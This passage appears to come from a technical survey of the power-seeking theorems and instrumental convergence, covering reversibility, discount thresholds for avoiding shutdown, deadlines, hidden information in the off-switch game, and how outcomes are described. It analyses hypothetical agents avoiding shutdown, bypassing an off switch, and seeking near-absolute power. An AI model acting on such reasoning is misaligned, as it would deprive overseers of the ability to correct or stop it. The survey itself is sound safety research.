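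A far-sighted robot therefore gains almost no POWER by going to a toolbox it could visit at any time. It may still have a good reason to go if its goal requires a tool now. But the claim that most goals favour going to the toolbox first needs another argument, because a robot that goes elsewhere first keeps nearly all its options.

Reversible actions also violate Proposition 6.9's condition that the agent can reach the states beyond the two actions only by taking one of them. If the agent can undo one of the two, it can return and do anything else, so the states reachable after the reversible action include every state it could reach before. Any third action therefore leads to some of the same states.

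Loops can also break the copy condition. Suppose going left commits an agent to patrolling three places in turn forever, while going right lets it choose among five separate two-place patrols. No relabelling turns a three-place patrol into a two-place one, so the right side contains no copy of the left. But if rewards are independent and uniform, a direct calculation shows that going right gives the higher average reward for about 87 percent of goals, so the prediction still holds without the condition, as it did for the failed shutdown attempt.

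The theorems about actions are most useful when a choice can't be undone, but even then we need to be careful about what they predict. Turner and colleagues discuss a robot crossing a room with a vase in it. They suggest that optimal policies tend to avoid breaking the vase immediately, because the robot can't repair it but can always break it later.

In the simplest version, the robot's first move takes it to its final spot, with the vase either intact or broken, and it can still break the vase from there. Half of goals favour leaving the vase intact and half favour breaking it, because swapping the rewards for "intact" and "broken" reverses the preference. Being able to break the vase later doesn't help a robot that wants it broken now. This even split counts as "most" by the definition, but it gives no basis for predicting what the robot will do.

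Now suppose the robot passes through one spot on the way to its final one, and can break the vase either at the start or between the two spots. With independent uniform rewards, half of goals favour an intact vase at the end, and a far-sighted robot with such a goal leaves it alone. The other half favour a broken vase at the end, but half of those favour having it intact at the first spot. About three quarters of goals therefore favour leaving the vase alone for now, although half favour breaking it eventually. Many goals can favour keeping an option open because they favour using it later, so a robot that spares the vase at first may still break it.

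### Short horizons, deadlines and finished tasks

In the two-room example with independent uniform rewards, an agent that cares only about the next step goes to whichever of L₀, R₀ and shutdown has the highest reward, so each is best for a third of goals. For agents that maximise average reward, going right was best for many more goals than either alternative. The results differ because the extra option on the right and the finality of shutdown matter only to an agent that cares about later steps.

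In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) give a threshold for how far-sighted an agent must be before it tends to avoid shutdown. They consider an agent in a situation unlike any in its training, where one action shuts it down. The agent receives the shutdown reward only once, and no reward is negative. The agent can also reach some *recurrent* states, which are states it can always return to. Let V be the expected number of visits it can make to such a state, with later visits discounted.

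The proof swaps the rewards of shutdown and the recurrent state. Suppose V is greater than 1 and a goal makes shutdown optimal. Then shutdown must have the higher reward, or the agent would do better by visiting the recurrent state repeatedly. After the swap, the recurrent state has the higher reward and the agent can collect it more than once, so shutdown is no longer optimal. If n recurrent states pass the test, avoiding shutdown is optimal under at least n/(n + 1) of the goals compatible with the agent's training, assuming those goals are equally likely.

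If the agent needs k steps to reach a recurrent state and can then stay there, V is γᵏ⁻¹/(1 − γ). V exceeds 1 for states up to 22 steps away at γ = 0.9, and up to 459 steps away at γ = 0.99. Suppose there are three such states, 5, 20 and 100 steps away. At γ = 0.9, V exceeds 1 for two of them, so the guaranteed share is 2/3. At γ = 0.99, it exceeds 1 for all three, and the share rises to 3/4. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) likewise presents the result as holding only for sufficiently high γ.

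This approach works better with randomness than the search for copies does. Krakovna and Kramar allow random transitions as long as the agent reaches the recurrent state with probability 1, and their inequality would still hold with some risk of failure. If the agent reaches that state on the next step with probability 0.8 and otherwise shuts down, V is at least 0.8/(1 − γ), which exceeds 1 when γ is above 0.2.

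But the proof depends heavily on shutdown giving a reward only once. In Turner and colleagues' model, a terminal state gives its reward on every later step. Suppose a goal gives 1 to shutdown, 0.95 to a recurrent state two steps away and 0 to the state in between. If we swap the first two rewards at γ = 0.9, shutdown is worth 8.55 and the recurrent state 8.1. Shutdown remains optimal because the recurrent state loses more value from the extra delay than it gains from its higher reward.

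A fixed deadline limits what an agent can gain by resisting. If the chess robot's run ends after N more steps whatever it does, and rewards are not discounted, staying on is worth N. The robot therefore blocks the switch only if the penalty for doing so is less than N. With a penalty of 5, it resists with ten steps left but not with three.

Deadlines do not remove convergence altogether. Turner and Tadepalli analyse *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which the player explores a temple, and consider goals that depend only on what is on the screen at step 1,000. Far more screens are possible for a player who has left the first room, because the player can have visited other rooms, scored different points and collected different items. An agent able to find the best final screen therefore leaves the room for most assignments of rewards to screens. If the screens outside outnumber those inside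 by at least n to 1, at least n times as many permutations of the rewards favour leaving as favour staying. The deadline still matters because if it came too soon for the player to leave the first room, none of the screens outside would be reachable.

Finishing a task differs from reaching a deadline because it depends on an agent's goal. A robot whose only goal is to deliver milk has a reason to avoid shutdown on its way back from the shop, but none after the delivery, unless it still needs to check that the milk has arrived. The theorems count every assignment of rewards to states, including those that keep giving reward after the milk arrives, so they don't account for a designer's knowledge that the task ends.

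A deadline is also less reassuring if the agent can move it. Thorstad discusses work by Carissa Cullen and colleagues in which agents collect coins on a small grid and can press a button to prolong the game. In one example, the game lasts two steps, or five if the agent presses the button. An ordinary reward-maximising agent often learns to press it, because a longer game lets it collect more coins.

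Cullen and colleagues instead trained agents to have preferences only between games of the same length. Such an agent should choose the length at random, then collect as many coins as that length allows. The trained agents came close to doing both. No reward function on states can express these preferences, because adding up rewards ranks games of every length against each other. The preferences therefore fall outside the theorems, and they remove one reason to resist shutdown.

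Thorstad objects that splitting choices evenly between short and long games makes agents less useful. For example, if the short game offers 1 coin and the long one 100, such an agent collects 50.5 on average instead of 100. The loss grows without limit as the long game offers more coins. That seems a fair complaint about agents whose work benefits from more time, but the agent's willingness to give up those extra coins also makes it indifferent to the button.

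### What the agent cannot see

Turner and colleagues expect their main conclusions to hold in partly observable tasks, where the agent doesn't always know its current state, but they have not proved this. Turner and Tadepalli do not assume optimality, and their central theorem does not require a finite environment, but they write that they do not see how to apply it to partly observable environments with infinitely many states. One standard method treats the agent's beliefs as the states, but there can be infinitely many possible beliefs, and the probabilities of moving between them are often irregular, so the earlier difficulty with randomness applies here too.

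Hidden information can completely remove the tendency for most goals to favor keeping options open. Suppose an agent can accept shutdown or stay on and open one of two doors, with outcome A behind one and B behind the other. If it knows which is which, staying on is best for 2/3 of goals under independent uniform utilities. If it has no idea, both doors give the same lottery, an even chance of A or B, and staying on is best for 1/2 of goals. Adding more unmarked doors doesn't help, because the agent has more possible outcomes but no more control over them. Letting the agent look behind the doors without penalty before it chooses would restore the full advantage. To apply a counting argument here, we have to count what the agent can bring about with the information it has.

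Hidden information can also create a reason to avoid shutdown. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) studies an AI assistant that has exactly the same payoffs as a perfectly rational human. The assistant can act immediately, shut itself off, or wait and let the human decide. In an earlier version of the game, by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the human knew everything the assistant knew, and the assistant never had a reason to avoid shutdown. In the 2024 version, the human and the assistant each know something the other doesn't.

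In their main example, the human wants to delete some files. Only the human knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows whether the code for the job is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code pays 0. Running it pays as follows:

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
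| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the human does best by approving on version 2.0 and refusing on version 1.0, for an average payoff of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4 if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern. This is the unique best plan, and it involves bypassing the off switch even though the assistant and the human have the same payoffs.

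The assistant bypasses the switch because the human can't tell which kind of code is waiting for approval. If the assistant could report this, the human would run legacy code only on version 1.0 and modern code only on version 2.0, for an average of (3 + 5)/4 = 2, and waiting would be best again. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that if either side can communicate everything it has observed, the other can make the decision alone without loss. They also prove that an assistant can always defer if its observations add nothing to the human's, and never needs to defer if the human's observations add nothing to its own.

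Between these extremes, more openness does not always produce more deference. Garber and colleagues construct cases in which the assistant defers less after the human gets more information, or after the assistant gets less, and limited communication can have the same effect. Their proofs cover a single decision, with a rational human whom the assistant can consult without penalty. The proofs also concern only one shared goal, so they show that an agent *can* have a reason to bypass its off switch when information is divided, but not what share of goals would give it one.

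## Does the count of options depend on how outcomes are described?

To say what share of goals favours an action, we need a list of the outcomes that a goal can value differently. The power-seeking theorems take this list as given, but a different list can change the prediction, as it did with the "game over" screens in Pac-Man.

Suppose a robot can accept shutdown, or stay on and paint a fence in any of nine shades. The share of goals for which staying on is best depends on which outcomes can differ in value, even though the robot can do the same things in every case. If the ten outcomes have values drawn independently from one continuous distribution, each is equally likely to be the best, so the share is 9/10. If the shades are three reds, three blues and three greens, and the values depend only on colour, there are four independent values and the share is 3/4. If the values depend only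 on whether the fence gets painted, there are two independent values and the share is 1/2.

Counting permutations of a goal also depends on how outcomes are described. A goal that gives 1 to shutdown and 0 to each of nine shades has ten distinct permutations. Nine of them favour staying on, because each gives 1 to a single shade. If no goal can single out a shade, the robot could not have any of those nine goals. The only swap left is between "off" and "painted", which gives one goal that favours shutdown and one that favours staying on.

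Tarsney also starts from a fixed, finite set of outcomes and treats any assignment of utilities as equally likely as each of its permutations. Applying this assumption to shades conflicts with applying it to colours. If the nine shades and shutdown have independent values, the value of the best red is the highest of three draws, while the value of shutdown is a single draw.

Adding options has little effect when the agent values them almost equally, even if the outcomes aren't exactly alike. Suppose painting has a base value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and each shade adds a bonus of at most 0.1. Shutdown's value is drawn independently from the same uniform distribution. If the largest bonus is b, staying on is best with probability 1/2 + b − b²/2, which is at most 0.595 however many shades there are.

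Splitting an outcome has a different effect if the agent can't choose among the pieces. Suppose shutdown leads at random to one of very many equally likely later situations, and the robot can't control which. If the situations have independent uniform values, shutdown is worth about 1/2. Staying on is better unless all nine shades are worth less than that, so it is best for about 99.8 percent of goals. If the robot could instead choose among nine versions of shutdown, staying on would be best for half of goals.

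### Dreamland

Thorstad uses this dependence on description to argue against Turner and colleagues. The argument has five steps:

1. Take the two-room example and replace the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a network in which every state is one step from every other. An agent that enters Dreamland can never leave.
2. If Dreamland is large enough, its options contain a copy of the options in either room.
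3. By Proposition 6.9, entering Dreamland is then at least as likely to be optimal as entering either room, for most reward distributions and at every discount rate.
4. Turner and colleagues infer from results of this kind that agents tend to avoid shutdown. By the same inference, agents tend to enter Dreamland and stay there.
5. Let each Dreamland state stand for a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. Most agents, even if nobody can get them to shut down, will then go and count sheep.

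The mathematics is sound. Three Dreamland states are enough to copy either room if the agent can also stay where it is. If Dreamland has 96 states and rewards are independent and uniform, entering it is best in the long run for at least 96 percent of goals, because only four states in the two rooms compete with those 96.

Thorstad offers defenders of the theorems two replies and finds a difficulty with each. They can accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, but then designers could easily remove the danger by teaching their agents about Dreamland. Or they can reply that a sophisticated agent would notice that the Dreamland states are much alike and value them similarly. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for this second reply but thinks it gives up the counting argument. If replacing shutdown with a vast network of states wouldn't change behaviour much, we can't conclude much from the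 fact that shutdown is a single state.

Accepting the conclusion helps designers less than it might seem. Dreamland attracts agents that care as much about the differences between sheep-counting states as about the differences between states outside it. A robot that only wants to play chess has no reason to enter, however many states Dreamland has, so teaching it about Dreamland would not change its behavior.

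The reply that the states are alike seems better, and it still allows counting if we count outcomes that can differ in value under an agent's goal, rather than states. Suppose the agent can choose from k such outcomes by staying on and m by shutting down. If all of these have independent values from the same distribution, staying on is best for a share k/(k + m) of goals. Adding Dreamland states raises m only if goals can assign them different values. If every goal assigns them all the same value, shutdown is again best for about 24 percent of goals in the two-room example.

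Shutdown therefore remains at a disadvantage in the Dreamland example, provided that goals depend on several differences among the outcomes outside Dreamland. We can't infer this condition from the number of states, so Thorstad is right that we can conclude little from that number alone. The condition is easy to believe for an agent that cares about the state of the world, because a city can differ in many more ways than a count of sheep can. It is harder to believe for an agent with one narrow task. Thorstad's other objection, that permutations do not describe how agents come to have goals, would remain even if everyone agreed on the list of outcomes.

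### Goals that depend on features

Designers rarely give every state its own reward. They reward something they can measure, such as dots eaten, touchdowns scored or a solved Rubik's cube. Turner therefore extended the argument to goals that depend on a few features of a state. If f₁(s), f₂(s) and so on are the features of state s, then

R(s) = w₁f₁(s) + w₂f₂(s) + …

and we permute the weights w₁, w₂ and so on instead of the rewards of individual states.

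In Turner's example, an agent on a small grid can go left to one of two final squares or right to one of three. On the left, one square has a triangle and the other is blank. On the right, one has a circle, one has a star and one is blank. If every square has an independent value, going right is best for 3/5 of goals. If the reward instead depends only on the shape, a blank square earns nothing. For any three different positive weights, four of the six ways to assign them to the shapes put the highest weight on the circle or the star, so going right is best for 2/3 of them. In this example, describing outcomes by their features therefore strengthens the tendency to go right.

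The argument works because the features preserve the symmetry of the grid. Swapping the triangle square with the circle square and then reading off the shape gives the same answer as reading off the shape first and then swapping the words "triangle" and "circle". Turner shows that when the order of these two steps doesn't matter, a symmetry among states gives a symmetry among features, and the usual argument applies to the weights.

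Coordinates on a grid can satisfy or break this condition. Suppose an agent at (0, 0) can go up to (0, 1) or right to (1, 0), and its reward is w₁x + w₂y. Swapping the weights turns any goal that favours going up into one that favours going right, so at least half of goals favour going right, and by the same reasoning at least half favour going up.

Now suppose the agent can go left and finish at (−1, 0) or (−1, −1), or go right and finish at (1, 0) or (1, 1). Negating both coordinates turns the left outcomes into the right ones, but swapping x with y doesn't. If a goal gives x and y a weight of −1 each, the agent goes left, and swapping the two equal weights changes nothing. Every permutation of this goal therefore favours going left, so no theorem could show that most permutations of every goal favour going right.

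If agents value squares by weighting x and y, adding squares on the right would not make going left rare. Suppose the right had a thousand final squares, all with positive x and with y at least 0, and the left still had only two. If every square had an independent value, going left would be best for about 0.2 percent of goals. But an agent with negative weights on both x and y still goes left, and a quarter of goals have two negative weights if each weight is independently as likely to be negative as positive.

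Features can also be too coarse to produce any tendency across goals. If they record only whether the agent is alive or dead, swapping the two weights turns each goal that favours survival into one that favours death, so there are equally many of each. Counting states in the same environment might instead give a ratio of 1,000 to 1 in favour of survival.

Turner gives a more general condition for any collection of goals someone might plausibly specify. Whenever a goal in the collection favours the smaller set of options, the swaps that make it favour the larger set must produce goals that are also in the collection. The usual argument then holds within the collection. The coordinate goals fail this condition because the only goals that would reverse the preference have weights of the opposite sign, which permuting the weights can't produce.

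Sometimes we can predict an agent's behavior from which reward weights are plausible, without using permutations. Turner discusses *StarCraft II*, a strategy game in which players gather resources and fight, and imagines a reward that is a weighted sum of the resources an agent holds at the end. If any weight is positive, the agent has reason to gather that resource, and it needs to survive to do so. If all the weights are negative, it has reason to throw its resources away, and after that, losing doesn't affect its reward. Few designers would want only negative weights, so we can expect the agent to gather resources.

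Goals can depend on the past as well. Suppose a machine chooses whether to stay on and then presses one of two buttons at each of ten steps. While it is on, one button turns its screen red and the other turns it blue. While it is off, the screen stays dark, but the formal model still allows it to choose a button. With independent values for every outcome a goal can register, the results are:

| What a goal can register | Outcomes if it stays on | Outcomes if it shuts down | Share of goals that favour staying on |
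|---|---|---|---|
| The last screen | 2 | 1 | 67% |
| The whole sequence of screens | 1,024 | 1 | 99.9% |
| The whole sequence of screens and buttons | 1,024 | 1,024 | 50% |

Turner reports the same pattern more generally. The tendency is moderate for goals about states, strong for goals about sequences of observations, and absent for goals that also depend on the agent's own actions. Few people would want a machine's goals to depend on which button it presses when none of the buttons does anything, so that last result is a poor forecast for real designs. Still, making goals depend on more detail can either strengthen the tendency or remove it.

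### Whose list of outcomes counts?

One could object that a modeller can get any answer by choosing what to include in the state. For example, a student might write about every action in a blog that nobody reads. If the modeller includes the blog in the state, every sequence of actions leads to a different state, and all states have equal POWER. The blog has the same effect as the record of buttons in the table.

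In *MDPs are not subjective*, Turner says he once accepted this objection but now thinks it is wrong. Engineers who train an agent choose how its observations and actions are encoded. If the agent's next observation depends only on its present observation and action, those choices and the way the task works determine the states. In Pac-Man, the states are the possible game screens. The claim that death by the red ghost is really "5 googolplex different terminal states" is therefore a factual claim about the encoding, and it is false. Turner agrees that if it were true, and reward functions could assign those states different rewards, optimal policies would tend to die immediately. He therefore already accepts the kind of conclusion that Dreamland yields, but only for agents whose encoding contains all those states.

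This answers the objection that the count is arbitrary, at least for a fully observed game. It identifies the reward functions a designer *could* write, a much larger set than the goals an agent is likely to have. For example, two camera images of the same wall that differ in one pixel are different states in the encoding, but hardly any useful goal distinguishes them. A camera also shows only part of the world, so the agent's next observation usually depends on more than the current image.

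To predict what an agent will do, we need to know which outcomes its goal distinguishes within its own model of the world. These distinctions may be coarser or finer than the designer's. A chess robot's goal might distinguish only winning from not winning, although its encoding represents every position separately. A designer might model shutdown as one state, while the agent distinguishes being off for an hour from being off for good, or cares who looks after its project in the meantime. If the agent can choose among these outcomes, shutdown offers more than one option. Turner has since said that the theorems are interesting when applied to an agent's internal goals and its own planning concepts, not to optimal policies under a reward function.

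When nobody knows which distinctions an agent makes, we can repeat the calculation with several plausible lists of outcomes. In the fence example, merging shades lowers the share of goals that favour staying on from 9/10 to 1/2, but no lower. In the same model, the share would fall below half only if the list included more versions of shutdown than of painting and the robot could choose among them. The way outcomes are described therefore affects the size of the tendency more than its direction.

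### What it means to promote a goal

The list of alternative actions matters too. The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin (2024), in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that Bostrom's case for instrumental convergence depends on leaving the alternatives vague. Sharadin reconstructs the case as follows. An agent has an instrumental reason to do something if and only if doing it promotes one of its goals. Acting to acquire extreme levels of resources promotes almost any goal. Therefore almost any superintelligent agent has a reason to do so. To assess the second premise, we need an account of what it means to promote a goal.

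On a probabilistic account, an action promotes a goal if it makes success more likely than some baseline, but the right baseline is hard to find. It can't be the chance of success if the agent does nothing, because doing nothing is sometimes the best way to succeed, as for a job applicant who will get the post unless they pester the committee. It also can't be the chance of success before the agent acts. Sharadin imagines an academic who has a 95 percent chance of tenure if they publish regularly and a 75 percent chance if they publish sporadically. Because the academic will very probably publish regularly, their chance beforehand is about 91 percent. Publishing sporadically would then count as working against tenure, even though it is far better than not publishing, which leaves almost no chance.

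Sharadin's solution is always to name the alternative. Doing one thing *rather than another* promotes a goal if it makes success more likely than the other would. The premise about resources then has two readings:

- Acquiring extreme resources rather than none promotes almost any goal. This is plausible, but it is dangerous only if agents often face that choice.
- Acquiring extreme resources rather than moderate ones promotes almost any goal. This would be dangerous, but it is false of many goals. Someone who wants a stick of gum from the corner shop is as likely to get it with $1 as with $1 million.

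Sharadin compares the reading with no resources to an argument about a man, Brett. Almost whatever Brett wants, cooking and eating people would serve him better than cooking and eating poison. This is a reason to fear him only if he is likely to face just those two choices. Similarly, a guaranteed basic income could ensure that no agent has to choose between extreme resources and none.

The power-seeking theorems already specify the alternative, since they compare one action or set of options with another. Tarsney's definition of convergence also avoids the word "promote", because it is based on how often an agent with random utilities would choose one option over another. But Sharadin's point about moderate resources applies to these approaches too, since a theorem that compares survival with shutdown gives no reason to expect an agent to prefer a fortune to a salary.

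A defender of Bostrom can reply that success is seldom certain. If $1 gives a 99 percent chance of getting the gum and more money would raise it to 99.9 percent, the extra money helps. Bostrom's paperclip checker relies on gains of this kind. And for open-ended goals, such as calculating as many digits of pi as possible, more computing power always seems useful.

Sharadin gives two answers about open-ended goals. First, nobody has shown that most of a superintelligent agent's possible goals are open-ended. Second, trying to acquire extreme resources is harder than trying to acquire moderate ones and can fail in worse ways, which resembles Gallow's remark about becoming a billionaire. Suppose an agent has a 90 percent chance of achieving its goal with moderate resources and a 99 percent chance with extreme ones, but no chance if it tries to get extreme resources and fails. The attempt is worthwhile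 only if it works more than about 91 percent of the time. A very capable agent might succeed that often, so the second answer depends on the agent's abilities and the opposition it faces. Likewise, a basic income would do little to restrain an agent whose goal requires more than moderate resources.

The other account Sharadin considers is based on fit. An action promotes a goal if it makes the world more like what the goal describes. If the goal is to count every grain of sand on a beach, counting one more grain promotes it, but gaining extreme resources does not, because resources are not part of the goal. On this account, acquiring resources promotes only goals that include resources, so there is no convergence.

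This seems to exclude too much. Filling a car with petrol doesn't by itself make the world more like one in which the driver is in Paris, yet it is an ordinary means of getting there. Sharadin acknowledges that supporters of the account usually add that increasing the chance of success can also promote a goal, which again raises the question of what to compare that chance with. Philosophers still disagree about what it means to promote a goal. *On Promoting the Dead Certain* (2017) defends a probabilistic account against an argument by Jeff Behrends, Joshua DiPaolo and Sharadin about desires that are certain to be satisfied whatever the agent does.

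## What can be predicted when every choice gains some options and loses others?

In most real choices, each alternative keeps open some options that the other closes. A person who moves abroad for work gains some prospects and gives up others, and a robot that explores a distant room may lack the battery to get back to its desk. Tarsney and Gallow both study how much we can predict about an agent facing such a choice if we know nothing about its goals. They represent this ignorance differently, which affects their answers.

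### Four meanings of "more power"

Tarsney treats an unknown goal as a randomly drawn utility function. There are at least three outcomes, every utility lies between 0 and 1, and the distribution must meet three conditions:

- It is *symmetric*: any assignment of utilities is as likely as each of its permutations.
- It is *regular*: every region of possible utility functions, however small, has some chance of containing the agent's.
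- It is *almost surely non-uniform*: the chance that the agent values all outcomes equally is zero, because such an agent would have no goal to pursue.

The utilities don't have to be independent or evenly spread. For example, most agents might find nearly every outcome acceptable, or most might find nearly every outcome worthless.

A random agent chooses between two actions that lead to different option sets. A ranking of option sets is *weakly* convergent if the agent is at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked set as the lower, *strictly* convergent if it is more likely to choose the higher-ranked set, and *absolutely* convergent if it chooses that set with probability 1. Each property must hold for every distribution that meets the three conditions. An indifferent agent chooses at random.

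Tarsney tests four rankings, each based on a different sense in which set S could give more power than set T:

| Ranking | S gives more power than T if | Convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | S contains every lottery in T and at least one more | Strict |
| Interiority | T lies inside S and nowhere touches its edge | Absolute |
| Permuted inclusion | Relabelling outcomes turns T into part of S | Weak |
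| Permuted interiority | Relabelling outcomes puts T inside S, away from its edge | Strict |

When S includes everything in T, an agent with S can do whatever it would have done with T, so it never prefers T. Some utility function also ranks the extra lottery in S strictly above everything in T. Slightly different utility functions do the same, and regularity gives them a positive probability. Agents with these utility functions choose S, and the others choose it at least half the time, so agents choose S more than half the time overall.

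Interiority lets the agent shift some probability from any outcome to any other. Suppose T is a fixed lottery with a one-in-three chance of each of three outcomes, and S lets the agent move up to one percentage point of probability from any outcome to any other. Every agent that prefers one outcome to another chooses S, because it can do better than T by moving probability to the outcome it prefers. It would even accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to get S instead of T.

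Tarsney uses these two rankings to support some of the usual convergent means. A dead agent has only one lottery left, and a living one could perhaps obtain the same lottery by doing nothing, in which case survival is better by inclusion. Free information never shrinks an option set, because the agent can ignore it. Money or computing power that helped with every aim would give the agent room in every direction. Tarsney acknowledges that all three cases are idealised. The survival case, for instance, assumes that a machine that stays on and does nothing has the same effects as one that is off. This would be false if people guarded the idle machine but not the one that was off.

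The permuted rankings cover more choices by ignoring *which* outcomes the agent can bring about. Permuted inclusion can leave the odds exactly even, as in this choice:

- Going up gives outcomes A, B and C with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6.
- Going down lets the agent choose between probabilities of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 and probabilities of 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6.

Going down gives more power because it offers the upper lottery with A and B swapped, plus an extra lottery. But agents that prefer A to B go up, agents that prefer B to A go down, and the two preferences are equally likely. The extra lottery doesn't make going down more likely, because it is useful only to agents that would have gone down anyway.

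Permuted interiority prevents this, because room in every direction always leads some agents, though not all, to choose S when they would otherwise have chosen T. Suppose T gives an 80 percent chance of A and a 10 percent chance each of B and C. S guarantees at least a 70 percent chance of B and 5 percent each of A and C, and lets the agent distribute the remaining 20 percent. Swapping the probabilities of A and B in T gives a point well inside S. But an agent that wants only A still chooses T, because T gives it an 80 percent chance of A and S gives at most 25 percent.

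For the two permuted results to hold, the relabelling must only swap pairs of outcomes, a restriction Tarsney doesn't state. Suppose the first lottery gives A with probability 2/3 and B with probability 1/3, while the second gives B with probability 2/3 and C with probability 1/3. Changing A to B, B to C and C to A turns the first lottery into the second, and the opposite rotation turns it back. Permuted inclusion therefore ranks them equal, so weak convergence would require agents to be equally likely to choose either. But an agent that wants only A takes the first lottery, while one that wants only B or only C takes the second. If nearly all goals are like this, about two thirds of agents choose the second. The argument does work with swaps of pairs, which are all that Turner and colleagues allow.

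### A choice that no ranking can settle

Many pairs of option sets are unranked by all four orderings. Tarsney proves that no improved ordering could rank every pair and still be convergent. With four outcomes, the proof compares two actions:

- *Remove* lets the agent rule out one outcome and then gives each of the other three with probability 1/3.
- *Boost* lets the agent raise one outcome's probability to 1/2 and gives each of the other three with probability 1/6.

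Suppose an agent's utilities are (0, 1, 1, 1), so that it wants only to avoid one outcome. Remove gives it a utility of 1 for certain, while Boost gives it at most 1/2 + 1/6 + 1/6 = 5/6. An agent with utilities (1, 0, 0, 0), which wants only one outcome, gets 1/3 from Remove and 1/2 from Boost. Permuting either agent's utilities doesn't change these values, because both actions treat the four outcomes alike.

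A random agent almost always chooses Remove if almost all goals are close to permutations of (0, 1, 1, 1), and Boost if almost all are close to permutations of (1, 0, 0, 0). Both distributions can meet all three conditions. Any ranking of the two actions, even a tie, is therefore wrong for one of these distributions, so no ranking of all pairs is even weakly convergent.

We can work out exactly which goals favour which action. If the utilities from worst to best are u₁, u₂, u₃ and u₄, the agent would remove the worst outcome or boost the best, and the values are

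Remove: (u₂ + u₃ + u₄)/3

Boost: (u₁ + u₂ + u₃ + 3u₄)/6

Subtracting Boost's value from Remove's gives (u₂ + u₃ − u₁ − u₄)/6, so Remove is better when the two middle outcomes have a higher total utility than the best and worst outcomes. An agent with utilities of 0, 0.7, 0.8 and 1 chooses Remove, and one with utilities of 0, 0.2, 0.3 and 1 chooses Boost. If the utilities are independent and uniform, each choice is better with probability 1/2, because replacing every utility v with 1 − v reverses the comparison without changing the distribution.

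Measuring power with a single number doesn't avoid the problem. One natural measure that Tarsney considers is the highest probability the agent can give to a set of outcomes, averaged over all sets. Remove and Boost both score 31/48, because Boost does better on single outcomes (1/2 versus 1/3), Remove does better on sets of three (1 versus 5/6), and the differences cancel. The share of agents that choose Remove can still be anywhere from almost none to almost all, so equal scores don't imply even odds. Turner and colleagues' POWER also gives every state a number, but only after someone has chosen a distribution of goals.

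Tarsney explains the result by distinguishing agents that are easy to please from those that are hard to please. Easy-to-please agents mainly want protection against a few bad outcomes, while hard-to-please agents want to make a few good ones more likely. These are different kinds of power, and an action can provide more of one and less of the other. We can still predict an agent's choice between Remove and Boost without knowing which outcomes it likes, as long as we know whether its goal is more like preventing one particular accident or finding one particular mineral.

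### When near-absolute power is within reach

Tarsney argues that prediction gets easier when an agent could gain a great deal of power. *Absolute power* is the ability to bring about any outcome with probability 1. An agent with absolute power can get its favourite outcome, so no alternative is better, whatever the agent's goal. Nobody has absolute power in practice. But near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty, is almost as useful, because small changes in the available probabilities change expected utility only slightly.

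Suppose an agent had the power to give any one of the four outcomes a probability of 0.99. If its best outcome has utility 1 and its worst has utility 0, this power gives it an expected utility of at least 0.99. The hard-to-please agent gets only 1/2 from Boost and 1/3 from Remove, so it would much rather have the power. The easy-to-please agent gets 5/6 from Boost, so it would also rather have the power than Boost. It would still choose Remove over the power, because Remove is certain to avoid the bad outcome, but the difference is at most 0.01.

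This applies to agents that are certain to get the power if they choose it. If an agent must instead try to get it, and failure brings its worst outcome, the hard-to-please agent does better by giving up Boost when the attempt has a better than 51 percent chance of success. The easy-to-please agent needs about an 84 percent chance because it has more to lose. Tarsney therefore expects near-absolute power to tempt most agents that have a good chance of getting it, unless their prospects are already very good or the attempt would require giving up a great deal.

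Today, even the most powerful people can't come close to absolute power. Seeking power also brings great risks and rules out some attractive options, such as a quiet private life. Tarsney thinks that if AI agents face similar limits, instrumental convergence may be of little use for predicting what they will do. How close an agent is to absolute power also depends on which outcomes its goal distinguishes. For example, a robot with a full set of paints may have almost complete control over the colour of a fence but very little over the exact pattern of brush marks.

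### Gallow's random desires

Gallow represents desires by giving a number to each complete history of the world. The numbers are drawn independently at random from distributions that are symmetric around the same average. Tarsney requires neither independence nor symmetry, so a population of mostly hard-to-please agents is possible in Tarsney's model but not in Gallow's.

In Gallow's model, the history also records which act the agent chose, so no two acts can lead to the same history. Gallow includes the act because an agent that wants to calculate digits of pi might prefer not to interrupt its work to take over more computers. A model in which the agent could care only about the final number of digits would exclude that preference by assumption.

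A random agent is therefore exactly as likely to prefer one act to another as the reverse, however different the acts' consequences. Any set of desires can be flipped by replacing every value that is x above the average with one that is x below it, and vice versa. The flipped desires are just as likely as the originals and reverse every preference.

With three or more acts, some can be more likely than others to be the best. No act can be best for more than half of agents, because the best act must beat every rival, and an act beats any particular rival for only half of them. Gallow also proves that each of *n* acts is best with probability at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹. With three acts, each therefore has a 25 to 50 percent chance of being best.

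An act is more likely to be best if it leaves less to chance. Suppose the values of all histories follow the same bell curve, with standard deviation σ. If an act leads to different histories with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, its expected utility has standard deviation

σ × √(p₁² + p₂² + …)

The expected value of an act with a certain result has standard deviation σ, while that of an act with four equally likely results has standard deviation σ/2, because high and low values partly cancel in an average. The certain act is therefore more often unusually good or unusually bad. If the only alternatives are two acts that each have four equally likely results, the certain act is best about 40 percent of the time and each alternative about 30 percent. In Gallow's own example with three acts, the probabilities are 38, 33 and 29 percent.

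Gallow sees no reason to think that this bias towards leaving less to chance favours Bostrom's convergent means. An agent can't foresee what it will decide after it has improved its own intelligence, and keeping a new and disruptive machine running may leave more to chance than turning it off. A world without people might be more predictable, but a plan to remove them would depend on how they responded, which is hard to predict.

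The size of the bias depends on the assumption that values are independent. Readers of an earlier draft of Gallow's *Instrumental Convergence?* objected that similar histories should have similar values. If the four histories each rival might lead to are similar enough that their values have a correlation of 0.9, the certain act is best only about 34 percent of the time, barely more than a third.

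### More choices later

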